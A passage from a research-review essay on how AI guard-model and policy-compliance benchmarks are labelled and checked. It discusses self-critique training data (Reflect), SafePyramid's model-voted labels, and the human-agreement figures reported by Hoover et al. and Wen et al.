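None of these guard models learns from corrected replies. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest method that does. A chatbot answers a question with a list of principles in its instructions, then scores its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. If it scores below 3 on any principles, it critiques the answer against those principles and revises it. The original and revised answers, along with the flagged principles, can later serve as training data.

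This is a cheap way to collect corrections that cite the principles involved. Unlike in the critique step of the original Constitutional AI method, which considered one principle at a time, the model has to work out which principles its answer violates.

A good revision is weak evidence that the chatbot cited the right principles. The chatbot sees the whole list of principles when it revises, so it can repair a fault it never flagged. Bell and colleagues mainly measure how well the final answers follow the principles, which would improve even if the citation was incomplete.

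If the chatbot wrongly scores an answer 3 or higher on every principle, it does not revise the answer, so the training pairs contain only faults it could already recognise. Because the chatbot writes, scores and corrects the answers itself, a misreading of a principle is likely to affect all three steps. People could test for both problems by listing the principles violated in a sample of original answers without seeing the chatbot's scores.

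### What people checked

People checked some of the labels behind these tests, but rarely in a way that measures agreement over which rule an output breaks. In SafePyramid, one model wrote each policy and three others voted on whether the conversation broke each rule. The voting models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which also made four of the ten general-purpose models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Any advantage this gave those four is probably small, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched the full list of broken rules on 53.8% of basic policies, almost the same as GPT-5.5.

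Domain experts then reviewed randomly chosen cases in two rounds and agreed with the models over 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues removed the cases where an expert rejected a label or found the rule or conversation ambiguous. They don't report how often the experts disagreed with one another, and they acknowledge that the benchmark has no human baseline.

The experts' 90% agreement is hard to interpret because it could refer to individual rules or to complete lists of rules. If it refers to individual rules and the disagreements are independent, an expert would accept the complete list for only about 18% of the 16-rule policies, and GPT-5.5's 54% would look impressive. If it refers to complete lists, the labels are much more reliable and the 54% would look mediocre.

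Zhang and colleagues also removed much of the usual cause of disagreement before anyone reviewed a case. Their checklist for policies with exceptions rules out words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" and requires criteria that two annotators would agree on. This makes sense for testing whether a model can follow a complicated policy, but the policies that companies and communities write are full of such words.

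In Hoover and colleagues' more detailed check, three annotators compared every rule with every chatbot turn in 743 training examples. A typical example had ten rules and six turns, so it required about 60 judgements. The researchers then merged these into one verdict per example and compared it with the dataset's label, which gave a kappa of 0.85. Given the sample's mix of passes and fails, that corresponds to agreement on roughly 93% of verdicts.

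Like the merged answers in the Sparrow study, these verdicts do not show whether annotators disagreed over which rule the chatbot broke. The annotators recorded enough information to compare rules directly, but Hoover and colleagues report only the merged result. They contrast their figure of 0.85 with 0.72 for WildGuard, an older safety dataset, but the WildGuard figure is for a different question, whether a response was a refusal.

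*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a human check of individual rule labels. Its benchmark has about 60,000 pairs, each with one written policy and one record of a web agent's actions. The policies are short rules, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. A language model labelled the pairs by imitating human examples, and people reviewed the cases where its labels were uncertain or inconsistent.

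When people independently relabelled 287 of the pairs, judging one short rule at a time, they agreed with the existing labels on 89.8%, which leaves about 29 disagreements. Wen and colleagues traced these mainly to ambiguous policies and to records that required specialist knowledge, even though they had already filtered out policies that were too broad or impossible to verify.

A high score against labels like these shows that a model applies a policy much as the labelling models do. It doesn't measure how often two people would cite different rules for the same output. The model trained on Lemmy's moderation logs learned from rules that people had cited, but only one moderator chose the rule for each removal. To measure human disagreement, researchers would need to have at least two people independently list the rules each output violates, and publish both lists before resolving differences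 or removing disputed cases.
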